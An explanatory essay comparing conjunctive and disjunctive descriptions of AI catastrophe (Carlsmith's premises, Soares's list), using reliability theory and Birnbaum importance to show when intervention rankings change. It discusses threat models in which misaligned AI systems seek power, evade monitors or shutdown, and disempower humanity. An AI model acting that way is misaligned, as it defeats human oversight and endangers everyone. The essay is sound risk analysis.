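# Do rankings of AI risk interventions depend on how the risk is described or on how its causes are connected?

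## Two ways of describing AI risk and the rankings drawn from them

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" for outcomes such as human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control to AI systems more capable than people. To estimate how likely a catastrophe is and decide what to do about it, they usually break it into parts. Some list everything that has to go wrong for it to happen, while others list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive.

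Two funders with the same budget and the same worry about AI might describe the risk differently. One thinks a catastrophe requires a chain of failures: someone builds dangerous systems, the systems turn out to have the wrong goals, people deploy them anyway, and nobody manages to stop them afterwards. She looks for the link that is cheapest to break and pays for work on it, perhaps on monitoring AI systems after release. The other thinks survival requires a long run of successes in laboratories, governments and the research itself, and that a single failure would be fatal. He doubts that any one project can help much, so he gives his money to a campaign to stop development. It is not obvious whether the two funders disagree about the world or only describe the same problem differently.

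### Carlsmith's six premises

The usual example of a "many things must go wrong" description is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also model the world accurately enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith gives six premises about what happens by 2070 and assigns a probability to each.

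| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (over $1 trillion in all) | 65% | 13.5% |
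| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure is conditional on the premises above it being true. The 40% in the third row, for instance, is Carlsmith's estimate if the systems are feasible and people badly want them. He can therefore multiply the figures in the column without assuming that the premises are independent.

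His doubts were spread across all the premises. He put 20% on the incentives not being strong, mostly because he thought collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work instead. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to come first and make people more cautious, and companies to have strong reasons of their own to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the disempowerment of everyone.

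The total of about 5% was a rough estimate. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. By the time he moved to the AI company Anthropic, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). That estimate didn't use the 2070 deadline or the six steps, so it does not measure quite the same thing.

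The argument can be made with fewer than six premises. An appendix to the 2021 report includes a version with three, which also gives an estimate of about 5%, and others that list the ways things could turn out fine. *Summary* (Harris 2023), a digest of a shorter version of the argument, also has only three steps.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

The standard example on the other side is *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), a forum post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Soares thinks most of the ways its arrival could go are ruinous, and he wrote the post because people kept assuming he saw ruin as a narrow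 outcome that humanity would somehow reach. He put the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

His list has about fifteen items under three headings, and he says under each heading that it is incomplete.

- The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. There must be some way of deploying an early AGI that prevents others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build and align its system, which very likely means either that it has no rival for several years or that all its rivals are cautious and friendly. Governments must not blunder in ways that wreck the attempt.
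- Alignment research has to get far enough. People must be working on it whose results feed directly into how AGI is built. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must be working productively. Their results must build on one another without too many slow steps in sequence, unless there is a great deal of time. Much of the work has to happen before there is an AGI to study, or else the world has to hold off deploying a misaligned one until the research is done.
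- The organisations that get there first have to behave well inside. The teams must care about alignment in the right way, and the bureaucracy must tell real solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure. Somebody must notice the danger signs. The team must not split, and must leak neither the technology nor the insights behind it.

Soares gives no probability for any single item, so his 90% can't be recomputed the way Carlsmith's 5% can. A hypothetical example shows how such a list can produce a number that high. If fifteen independent things each had an 85% chance of going right, the chance of all fifteen going right would be under 9%. Soares himself says that the items are correlated, because a civilisation able to solve one is more likely to solve the rest, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the individual chances. He also says that some items can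 make up for others, so a good enough technical solution might compensate for poor coordination. Most of his remaining hope comes from the possibility that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be, or that his whole model is wrong.

The list covers only misalignment. Soares defers deliberate misuse of AI because he is fairly optimistic about it once everything else has gone well. The list also relies on an assumption that isn't one of its items. A commenter called titotal objected that the post treats it as nearly certain that an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the assumption, mainly by arguing that human scientific ability is far below what is possible. Without a similar assumption, a failure on Soares's list would be bad but not necessarily the end of humanity.

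### Factors, interventions and rankings

Suppose the food in a household freezer spoils only if the mains power fails and the backup battery is flat. "The power fails" and "the battery is flat" are factors, meaning conditions that either hold or do not. The risk is conjunctive because both factors must hold for the food to spoil. If the chance of a power cut is 20%, the chance of a flat battery is 50%, and the two are independent, the chance of spoiled food is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

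Now take a freezer with no battery and a faulty door. The food spoils if either the power fails or the door swings open, so this is a disjunctive risk. With the same probabilities of 20% and 50%, the chance that neither happens is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the chance of spoilage is 60%.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a conjunctive risk is never more probable than any one of its conditions, and a disjunctive risk is never less probable than any one of them. The page classifies Carlsmith's account as conjunctive and Soares's as disjunctive, since failure on any one item of Soares's list would be enough to cause ruin. It also cites comments that Soares published in November 2021 on Carlsmith's draft. It treats both types as simplifications because a real disaster might follow from two conditions together, or from a third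 on its own.

An intervention is an action that changes a factor or its probability, such as replacing the battery. Checking the battery and finding it charged is not an intervention, because the owner learns something but the freezer doesn't change.

The marginal effect of a factor is how much the probability of the bad outcome changes when the factor's probability changes a little. In the freezer with the battery, lowering the chance of a power cut by one percentage point reduces the risk by half a point, while lowering the chance of a flat battery by the same amount reduces it by a fifth of a point. In the freezer with the bad door, a one-point drop in the chance of a power cut again reduces the risk by half a point, but a one-point drop in the chance of a bad door reduces it by four fifths of a point.

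An intervention ranking orders actions by how much each lowers the probability of the bad outcome for the same effort. It therefore depends on how much that effort changes each cause, as well as on the marginal effect of each cause. For example, a household can do very little about the electricity grid, but if buying a new battery cuts the chance of a flat battery from 50% to 5%, the risk of spoiled food falls from 10% to 1%. Buying the battery ranks first, even though cutting the chance of a power cut by one percentage point would lower the risk more than cutting the chance of a flat battery by the same amount.

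In the AI case, there are two descriptions of one world, and it is hard to say whether this is like having two different freezers, which would unsurprisingly need different repairs, or like describing one freezer twice.

### What people infer from each description

Neither of the standard examples contains a ranking. Carlsmith says he is not addressing which interventions are available, and Soares lists what has to go right without saying where additional money or researchers should go. The rankings come from other people, who infer them from one of the descriptions.

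People who describe AI risk as conjunctive tend to infer that funders should target whichever condition costs least to prevent. If a catastrophe requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to be true, making any one of them false prevents it, at least by that route. People seldom state the inference this baldly in print, but a forum post called *AI doom is not only disjunctive* comes close. Its author argues that four things must all happen for a given AGI project to cause doom, and guesses a probability of each for the first such project: the system has goals that give it reason to take over (35%), its builders fail to align it (25%), it gets access to real-world resources (75%), and it is powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, so together they give 5.25%.

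To avoid doom, at least one of the four has to fail for every AGI ever built. There will probably be many, so the author's overall estimate of the risk is about 25%. If the first system is fairly unlikely to kill everyone and the total risk is several times higher, most of the danger comes from later systems and later builders. The post therefore prioritizes both alignment methods that keep working as systems become more powerful and limits on how many actors can build AGI. The author thinks arguing over whether doom is conjunctive or disjunctive is largely unhelpful, and offers these priorities only if one is going to use that frame at all.

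People tend to infer from a disjunctive description that every gap must be closed or development halted. If any one failure is enough for catastrophe, fixing one leaves the others open, and a programme that deals with half of them may reduce the risk very little. After a conversation with Soares, Alex Lintz drew a milder version of this conclusion in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022). Lintz assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI means doom, and says that avoiding it takes some sufficient combination of technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between those who could deploy. A strategy aimed at only one of these is unlikely to be enough, so people worried about AI risk may have to take ambitious action in several directions at once. The pillars can substitute for one another to a degree. If success takes 100 points, a split of 90,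 5 and 5 would do as well as one of 33, 33 and 34, though each pillar generally needs at least a little.

The call for a halt extends the same reasoning. If nobody can close all the gaps in time, the only option left is not to build the AI. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) calls a global stop to frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) "our only reasonable hope". The reasons in the title are short timelines and a high probability of doom, and a person could accept both without believing that the risk is disjunctive.

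In practice, how people describe the risk only loosely matches what they prioritize. Carlsmith, whose report is the standard example of a conjunctive description, wrote in a 2025 post that restraining AI development is extremely important, and that he supports preventing anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He also wants investment in making frontier systems safe, and does not think restraint should be the only focus. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, arguing, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), that the world needs the time to prepare. So "break the cheapest link" and "close every gap or halt" are best treated as claims that still need testing.

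There are three views of how the descriptions relate to the rankings. The first is that the two descriptions state the same claim, so neither can support a priority that the other does not. The second is that some risks really are conjunctive and others disjunctive, depending on which failures are in fact enough to cause catastrophe, and that the right priorities follow from this difference. The third is that people give different probabilities when the same risk is described differently, and then set their priorities by those probabilities.

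## The view that the two descriptions are interchangeable

### An argument about too many ANDs

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell doubted that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, was doing useful work. He raised his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, one of its major donors, in a phone call and then in six weeks of emails. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

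Karnofsky expected that the first AGI, if one appeared suddenly, would work like Google Maps. It would calculate and report the best course of action, and people would decide whether to follow it. The Institute's research would be of little use for such a system. Tallinn restated this position as three claims joined by AND: the first AGI would be of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that all three were true. Tallinn himself put the probability below 10% based on a "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably below 1% after weighing the other evidence.

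Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position, though it was close enough for the moment. He doubted that they disagreed about the mathematics of conjunctions. But he said they had no well-defined probabilities to work with, and that any forecast "can be rephrased so that it sounds like the product of indefinitely many conjunctions". He thought the Institute's work would be useful only if many questionable things were all true. Tallinn thought the same about the Google Maps scenario, so each could use the heuristic against the other.

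The argument was about whether the Institute deserved support, which is a question of priorities. Tallinn thought their different estimates for the Google Maps scenario were enough to explain why they valued the Institute differently. Counting the ANDs didn't help either of them find out whose estimate was better.

The LessWrong forum post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* soon quoted Karnofsky's remark. It was a reply to people around the Institute who called the case for AI risk disjunctive because there are many routes to disaster. The post gave two versions of a prediction that a shopper, Mary, will go to the supermarket to buy something. In the OR version, she goes if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. In the AND version, she goes if she has money, has some needs, and the shop is open. A commenter called the choice between the two a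 false dichotomy, writing that any Boolean function (a rule that takes true-or-false statements and returns true or false) "can be represented as a disjunction of conjunctive terms" or the other way round.

The forum author who put the risk from the first AGI project at about 5% similarly argues that people can express any event with as many ANDs or ORs as they like. If ten independent conditions are each 99% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 90%, even though requiring ten conditions sounds demanding.

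These writers have different operations in mind, though. One can negate a description, rearrange it, or split one of its factors into several, and only splitting changes the list of factors.

### De Morgan's laws

De Morgan's laws are rules for negating ANDs and ORs. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B", and "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A, and not B". The freezer with a backup battery keeps its food if the power stays on or the battery is charged, so its safety is disjunctive and its spoilage is conjunctive, though both descriptions are of the same freezer.

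Likewise, if AI catastrophe requires A, B and C, then survival requires at least one of not-A, not-B or not-C. Calling AI risk "conjunctive" therefore means little until the speaker says whether it is catastrophe or survival that requires all the conditions to hold. Soares calls ruin disjunctive because he thinks survival is conjunctive, and the two claims are equivalent.

It's easy to get this wrong by going on tone. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive:

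- science never gets as far as extremely powerful AI
- humanity bans the research
- the powerful systems have goals that leave people alone
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that don't

Like Soares's list, the paper is about what has to go right. Soares needs every item to go right, but here one success out of four is enough. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so the risk is conjunctive, like Carlsmith's. The paper notes in a footnote that negating any premise of an earlier argument for doom, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, gives a survival story.

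In his reply to the paper, Dung points out a practical difference between the two directions. People who list survival stories will probably miss some and overestimate the risk, while people who list routes to destruction will miss some of those and underestimate it. He thinks the paper neglects a survival story in which many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, stop one another from taking over. Adding a catch-all story wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He recommends using both methods, with survival stories giving an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

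The bounds follow from the difference between "if" and "only if". Suppose catastrophe follows if all six of Carlsmith's premises are true. Then humanity survives only if at least one premise is false. But a false premise doesn't guarantee survival, since there may be other routes to catastrophe. Now suppose humanity survives if any of the four layers works. Then catastrophe happens only if all four fail, and even then it might not happen, since there may be a fifth way to survive. De Morgan's laws turn a list of causes into a complete description of survival only if the list is complete.

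### Normal forms, cut sets and path sets

Most real risks mix ANDs and ORs. *Component importance in coherent systems with exchangeable components*, a paper in reliability theory (the mathematics of how systems fail), gives an example with three components. The system works if component 2 works, or if components 1 and 3 both work. This can be written as max(x₂, min(x₁, x₃)), where max means OR, min means AND, and each x is 1 if the component works and 0 if it has failed.

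This becomes a toy model of AI risk if component 1 is "monitors notice misbehaviour", component 2 is "the system is aligned" and component 3 is "operators can shut the system down". Humanity survives if the system is aligned, or if monitors notice misbehaviour and operators can shut the system down.

A path set is a group of components that keeps the system working as long as they all work. In this example the path sets are {2}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Only {2} and {1, 3} are minimal, meaning that every member is needed. A cut set is a group of components whose joint failure brings the system down. The minimal cut sets here are {1, 2} (misaligned and unnoticed) and {2, 3} (misaligned and unstoppable).

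Those sets give four ways to write the same rule.

| | As an OR of ANDs | As an AND of ORs |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe happens if | (misaligned and unnoticed) or (misaligned and unstoppable) | misaligned and (unnoticed or unstoppable) |
| Humanity survives if | aligned or (noticed and stoppable) | (aligned or noticed) and (aligned or stoppable) |

The top left cell lists the minimal cut sets, and the bottom left cell the minimal path sets. Logicians call an OR of ANDs a disjunctive normal form and an AND of ORs a conjunctive normal form. Every structure function can be written in both forms, so the commenter who wrote "Take your pick" was right about any single rule. You can get the first form by listing every combination of factors (eight, for three factors), keeping those that lead to catastrophe, and joining them with OR. You can get the second by doing the same for survival and negating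 the result with De Morgan's laws.

The two supermarket lists, however, are not equivalent. "Has some needs" on the AND list covers all three items on the OR list, but the OR list omits money and opening hours. The complete rule is that Mary buys something if she has money, the shop is open, and she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. Suppose each need has an independent 50% chance, so that the chance of at least one is 87.5%. If she has money with probability 90% and the shop is open with probability 80%, also independently, the chance that she buys something is 63%. Using only the OR list would give 87.5%. The post makes much the same point, that the OR version hides requirements.

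One reader of *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* suggested putting an argument into conjunctive normal form to see how conjunctive it is. This works reasonably well if everyone has already agreed on the factors. After simplification, a pure AND becomes a string of single conditions, and a pure OR becomes one long bracket of alternatives. Mary's shopping becomes two single conditions and a bracket of three. But the result only describes the rule for that list of factors, and people can choose other lists.

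Cut and path sets also assume that the system is what engineers call coherent, meaning that fixing a component never makes the system worse. Dung's scenario of AI systems that hold one another in check may not be coherent, because removing one misaligned system might free another to take over. A noncoherent rule still has both normal forms, but some terms must include the absence of one danger as well as the presence of others.

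### Splitting a factor into more factors

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company deploys a system despite warnings. Someone could split this into "the warnings reach the managers" (80%) and "the managers deploy anyway, given that they were warned" (50%). There are now two factors instead of one, but their product is still 40%. Anyone can keep splitting factors this way, because conditional probabilities multiply along a chain, as Carlsmith's do.

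Karnofsky's remark is about this kind of rewriting. A 10% risk can be written as the product of ten conditional probabilities of about 79% each, and a 90% risk as the product of ten of about 99% each. A reader can't infer the size of the risk from the number of steps without also knowing the probabilities.

Tallinn's heuristic still has some use. If three steps have a combined probability under 10%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is less than about 46%. For a combined probability of 99%, the mean has to be about 99.7%. Put this way, the disagreement is over whether each step in the Google Maps scenario is nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened, which two people could discuss.

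The LessWrong post made a related argument about definitions. It argued that a precise definition of "explosive recursive self-improvement" would be a long list of statements that all have to be true, so the conclusion would look less likely. But a longer definition of the same event can't lower its probability. If spelling it out reveals a step that someone had overlooked and now doubts, their estimate should fall because of that doubt.

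Splitting the original 40% does give a strategist a new option, because it reveals "managers go ahead anyway" as a possible target for a whistleblower law. Whether splitting changes what a strategist can rank is a separate question from whether rewriting with a fixed list of factors can change it.

### Why rewriting leaves a ranking alone

Negating or rearranging a description provably cannot change how interventions rank if the factors, probabilities and interventions stay the same.

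Let x stand for one complete combination of factors, such as "misaligned, deployed, not recovered". Let φ(x) be the structure function, which is 1 if catastrophe follows from x and 0 if it doesn't. Let P(x) be the probability of that combination. The risk is the total probability of all the combinations that lead to catastrophe:

R = Σ φ(x) P(x)

An intervention a changes the probabilities from P(x) to Pₐ(x). The amount by which it lowers the risk is

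R − Rₐ = Σ φ(x) [P(x) − Pₐ(x)]

Replacing the formula for φ with a logically equivalent one leaves every φ(x) in the sum unchanged, because logically equivalent formulas give the same answer for every x. P(x) and Pₐ(x) also stay the same, because they depend on the world and the intervention, which haven't changed. Every intervention therefore lowers the risk by as much as before. If its cost is also unchanged, it keeps its place in the ranking.

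Describing the outcome as survival replaces φ with 1 − φ. The intervention changes the probability of survival from 1 − R to 1 − Rₐ. The gain is R − Rₐ, the same as the reduction in risk.

The proof doesn't assume that the factors are independent or that the interventions are small. If two failures tend to occur together, P already includes that, and if reducing one failure also reduces another, Pₐ includes that too. Two people who get different rankings must therefore disagree about φ, P, Pₐ or the costs, or one of them has made an arithmetic mistake.

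A hypothetical catastrophe requires three independent events: the system is misaligned (probability 0.5), its developers deploy it despite warnings (0.4), and people fail to recover afterwards (0.5). The risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. A research programme would cut the chance of misalignment to 0.4, and a licensing rule that costs the same would cut the chance of deployment to 0.2.

The table divides survival into three non-overlapping cases: the system is aligned, it is misaligned but nobody deploys it, or it is misaligned and someone deploys it but people recover.

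| | Aligned | Misaligned, not deployed | Misaligned and deployed, but people recover | Total survival | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Research programme | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Licensing rule | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the three failure probabilities gives the values in the last column, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 with the research and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 with the licensing rule. Adding up the survival cases gives gains of 0.02 for the research and 0.05 for the licensing rule. The licensing rule is better by 0.03 in both calculations.

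The two descriptions can still give different impressions. The licensing rule halves the risk of catastrophe (from 0.10 to 0.05), but it raises the chance of survival by less than 6% (from 0.90 to 0.95). Both interventions start from the same baseline, so dividing their effects by it changes how impressive each one sounds but not how they rank.

### Birnbaum's importance measure

Reliability engineers have a standard version of the marginal effect, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969 to measure how much each component matters to a system. Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, give three ways to calculate it for independent components, all of which produce the same number.

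The first is to take the partial derivative, which measures how fast the system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes and the others stay fixed. The second is to compare the system's reliability when the component certainly works and when it has certainly failed. The third is to find the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where whether the system works depends on this one.

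In the example, deployment is critical when the system is misaligned and people would fail to recover, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Misalignment is critical when developers would deploy the system and people would fail to recover, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The probability that failure to recover is critical is also 0.20. With the other factors held fixed, the change in risk is proportional to the change in one factor's probability, so these figures work for large interventions as well as small ones. Cutting the probability of deployment by 0.2 lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and cutting the probability of misalignment by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, as in the table.

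Rausand writes the derivative both as the effect of a component's reliability on the system's reliability and as the effect of the component's unreliability on the system's unreliability, and the two are equal. This is the invariance result for the special case of independent components. Birnbaum's original definition assumes independence, so it fails when one cause can disable several components at once, whereas the proof above still holds. The original measure was also meant for coherent systems, though Andrews and Beeson later extended it to noncoherent ones.

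A component's Birnbaum measure doesn't depend on its own reliability. Deployment ranks first because the other two failures are more likely, and an extra safeguard does the most good where everything else is likely to fail. In the survival-story picture, if the four layers fail independently, an extra percentage point of reliability helps most in the layer that was already the most reliable. This fits the view of Cappelen and colleagues that each survival story calls for its own kind of work (using accidents to win support for a ban, for example, or creating conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with people), and that people should choose their plans according to which stories they find plausible. Someone who started from the four failures and used the same probabilities would make the same choice.

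People with identical models can still disagree if they mean different things by "important". Another measure in Rausand's slides, the improvement potential, is how much the system would gain if a component became perfect. When catastrophe needs every component to fail, making any one of them perfect removes the whole risk, so each of the three factors in the example would score 0.10. People who say to break whichever link is cheapest probably have this measure in mind. If they can remove any link completely, only the cost matters. If they can only make a failure less likely, the Birnbaum measures also matter, which were 0.25 for deployment and 0.20 for the others.

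### Rules that no rewriting connects

The invariance result applies to different ways of writing the same rule. "Catastrophe needs all three failures" and "any one of the three failures is enough" are different rules. Suppose the system is misaligned, but nobody deploys it and people could recover if they did. Humanity survives under the first rule but not the second. A rewriting must give the same answer for every combination of failures, so this one disagreement shows that neither rule is a rewriting of the other. The rules disagree about six of the eight combinations and agree only when no failures occur or all three do.

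With the probabilities unchanged, the risk is 0.10 if catastrophe needs all three failures and 0.85 if any one is enough. The priorities change as well. Suppose a funder can cut the probability of either misalignment or deployment by ten percentage points for the same money. Under the first rule, cutting misalignment lowers the risk by 0.020 and cutting deployment lowers it by 0.025, so deployment comes first. Under the second, cutting misalignment lowers the risk by 0.030 and cutting deployment still lowers it by 0.025, so misalignment comes first. Rausand shows the same reversal for two components. The less reliable component has the higher Birnbaum measure when the system needs both to work, and the more reliable one has it when either is enough.

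The 2011 commenter's claim of a "false dichotomy" goes too far if it means that nobody can disagree about whether AI risk is conjunctive. Being able to write a rule in different ways doesn't let people choose which rule is true.

It's hard to tell whether Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what leads to ruin or about how likely it is, because their lists don't have the same factors. It might help to consider a misaligned AGI that people deploy but then manage to shut down. Carlsmith counts this as survival and gives it a fair amount of probability. Soares might say that misalignment is enough for ruin, which would be a different rule. Or he might accept that a successful shutdown would save everyone but say that it will almost never happen, in which case he could be using Carlsmith's rule with a different probability.

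## The view that some risks really are conjunctive or disjunctive

### What Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about

Soares gave a partial answer in his comments on Carlsmith's report, published with Carlsmith's point-by-point replies as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The published exchange also includes Rob Bensinger's partial summaries of Soares's further replies.

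Soares put his own probabilities into Carlsmith's three-step version of the argument. He gave 85% to people being able to build the relevant systems by 2070, 95% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and 95% to the deployed misaligned systems causing an existential catastrophe. Multiplied, these come to 77%, against Carlsmith's 5%. Soares's remaining 5% on the last step covers worlds where people deploy misaligned systems and survive, so he accepts that a successful recovery would save everyone but thinks it very unlikely.

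Carlsmith described a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before the world stops it by turning off the internet. He thought this could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares allowed that it might change enough minds, but he didn't expect such a disaster, because few systems could do that much damage and no more. In this case, they use the same rule with different probabilities. Carlsmith guessed that they differed because he gave more weight to things turning out well on many separate questions, such as how hard alignment is and how competently the world responds, and that this added up.

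Elsewhere in the exchange their rules do differ. Soares complained that Carlsmith had described catastrophe as a conjunction and survival as a disjunction, which he thought made the risk look too small. He wanted to see survival described as a conjunction as well, and gave an example. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it needs all of these:

- at least 20 years to prepare
- an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy
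- a research culture that is conscious of alignment and competent at it

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers weren't his and that he only wanted to show what such an argument looks like.

The rule in Soares's example differs in substance from Carlsmith's argument. If AGI arrives in 15 years, alignment is pretty easy and the research culture is competent, humanity still dies under Soares's rule, because it had less than 20 years. Carlsmith's argument doesn't lead to catastrophe in that world, because one of its premises, that aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, is false there. He admits that people might bungle an easy alignment problem, though he doubts that such exceptions make up most of the risk.

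Soares said that the difficulty is to reconcile a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival. If catastrophe needs all of Carlsmith's premises, its probability is at most about 5% (a point or two more with the exceptions he allows). If survival needs all three of the conditions above, its probability is at most 22.5%. One or the other has to happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the two maximums add up to less than 30%. Either some of the probabilities are too low, or one of the lists includes something that isn't necessary. With Soares's 77% in place of Carlsmith's 5%, the maximums add up to about 99%, so the two kinds of account can be nearly consistent.

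### Which failures are enough

Carlsmith objected to the word "all", replying that the argument depends mostly on how likely humanity is to need all three conditions, a probability clearly below 100%. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve a pretty easy version of the problem. He also wasn't sure what a probability of "needing all three" would mean, since he didn't like putting probabilities on what his own probabilities should be.

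One way around that puzzle is to give each combination of conditions its own chance of survival. If the three conditions are independent and have the probabilities above, the chance is 22.5% that all three hold, 45% that exactly two do, 27.5% that only one does, and 5% that none does. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if all three hold, has a 40% chance if two do, a 10% chance if only one does, and no chance if none does. Its overall chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.18 + 0.0275, or about 43%. This is nearly double the original figure, though the probabilities of the three conditions haven't changed.

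Soares doesn't hold the strict rule either, since he allows that some items on his 2022 list can make up for others. If neither man thinks a single failure always decides the outcome, they have to argue about which combinations of failures do.

How the conditions combine can change the priorities as well as the total risk. The table applies three possible rules to the same three probabilities. Its last three columns give each condition's marginal effect on the chance of survival.

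| Humanity survives if it has | Chance of survival | Enough time | Easy alignment | Competent culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three conditions | 22.5% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| at least two | 67.5% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| at least one | 95% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Suppose a funder can raise the probability of either enough time or a competent culture by one percentage point for the same money. She should spend it on having more time if humanity needs all three conditions, and on improving the culture if one or two of them would be enough.

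Under the rule in the middle row, no single success guarantees survival and no single failure rules it out, so the rule is neither conjunctive nor disjunctive. A realistic rule would probably be less symmetrical than any of these. For example, excellent technical work might make up for bad coordination, but excellent coordination without any technical work might only delay the problem.

### What "real structure" could mean

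Carlsmith thought that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation captures. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating its probability should break it into parts and judge them more or less independently. Other arguments are less conjunctive than they look, and he said it takes a kind of taste to tell how far to break them up.

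He added that if some underlying fact drives several premises, it should become a premise itself. His example was Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. If that depends on whether Trump is an effective campaigner, a forecaster should ask about that directly, and then add the chance that he wins without being one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a candidate has to win three contests and has a 50% chance of being an effective campaigner. An effective campaigner wins each contest with probability 90%, and an ineffective one with probability 20%. The candidate's chance in any one contest is 55%, and multiplying three of those gives about 17%. Making effectiveness a premise gives 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or about 37%.

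According to Bensinger's summary, Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive. But he and Carlsmith may not have been agreeing about the same thing, because "structure" could mean either how things work or what people are unsure about.

On this view, whether a risk is conjunctive or disjunctive depends on how its causes are connected. Similarly, one dead bulb turns off a whole string of lights if the string is wired in series, but the other bulbs stay lit if it is wired in parallel. Describing the string differently doesn't change the wiring, and an electrician can check which kind it is by unscrewing a bulb.

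Soares's view that survival needs many successes is partly a claim about mechanism. He thinks a misaligned AI could design nanomachines that kill everyone at once, so somebody has to use an aligned AI to stop every other system from doing this. Getting 90% of the way to a design for that rescue would let people do many other things, but it wouldn't save 90% of the world. Carlsmith expects more chances to correct failures, because he thinks people will deploy systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong, and take away the systems' influence when there are problems. He worries that imagining one "big red deploy button" would be misleading.

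Nobody can directly test who is right about this, so Soares and Carlsmith argued from other disasters. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning that hadn't led the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed out that countries had reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. These cases are better evidence about how often society learns from a failure than about whether it would get the chance to. Soares thinks it mostly wouldn't, because the first serious failure would probably kill everyone.

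"Structure" could also mean how many separate things people are unsure about. Carlsmith defended three steps as close to the minimum because reasonable people can doubt, for largely unrelated reasons, that AI will arrive by 2070, that alignment is a real problem, and that humanity will fail and die. But he also suggested an argument with only two steps, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at Soares's institute are right about the chance of doom if it does. The events leading to catastrophe are the same in both arguments, but the second combines the doubts about alignment, deployment and recovery into a single doubt about whether a particular group of people understands the subject. Carlsmith saw no real connection between how easy alignment is and how soon AGI arrives, but thought that whether Yudkowsky is right in general would affect the answers to both.

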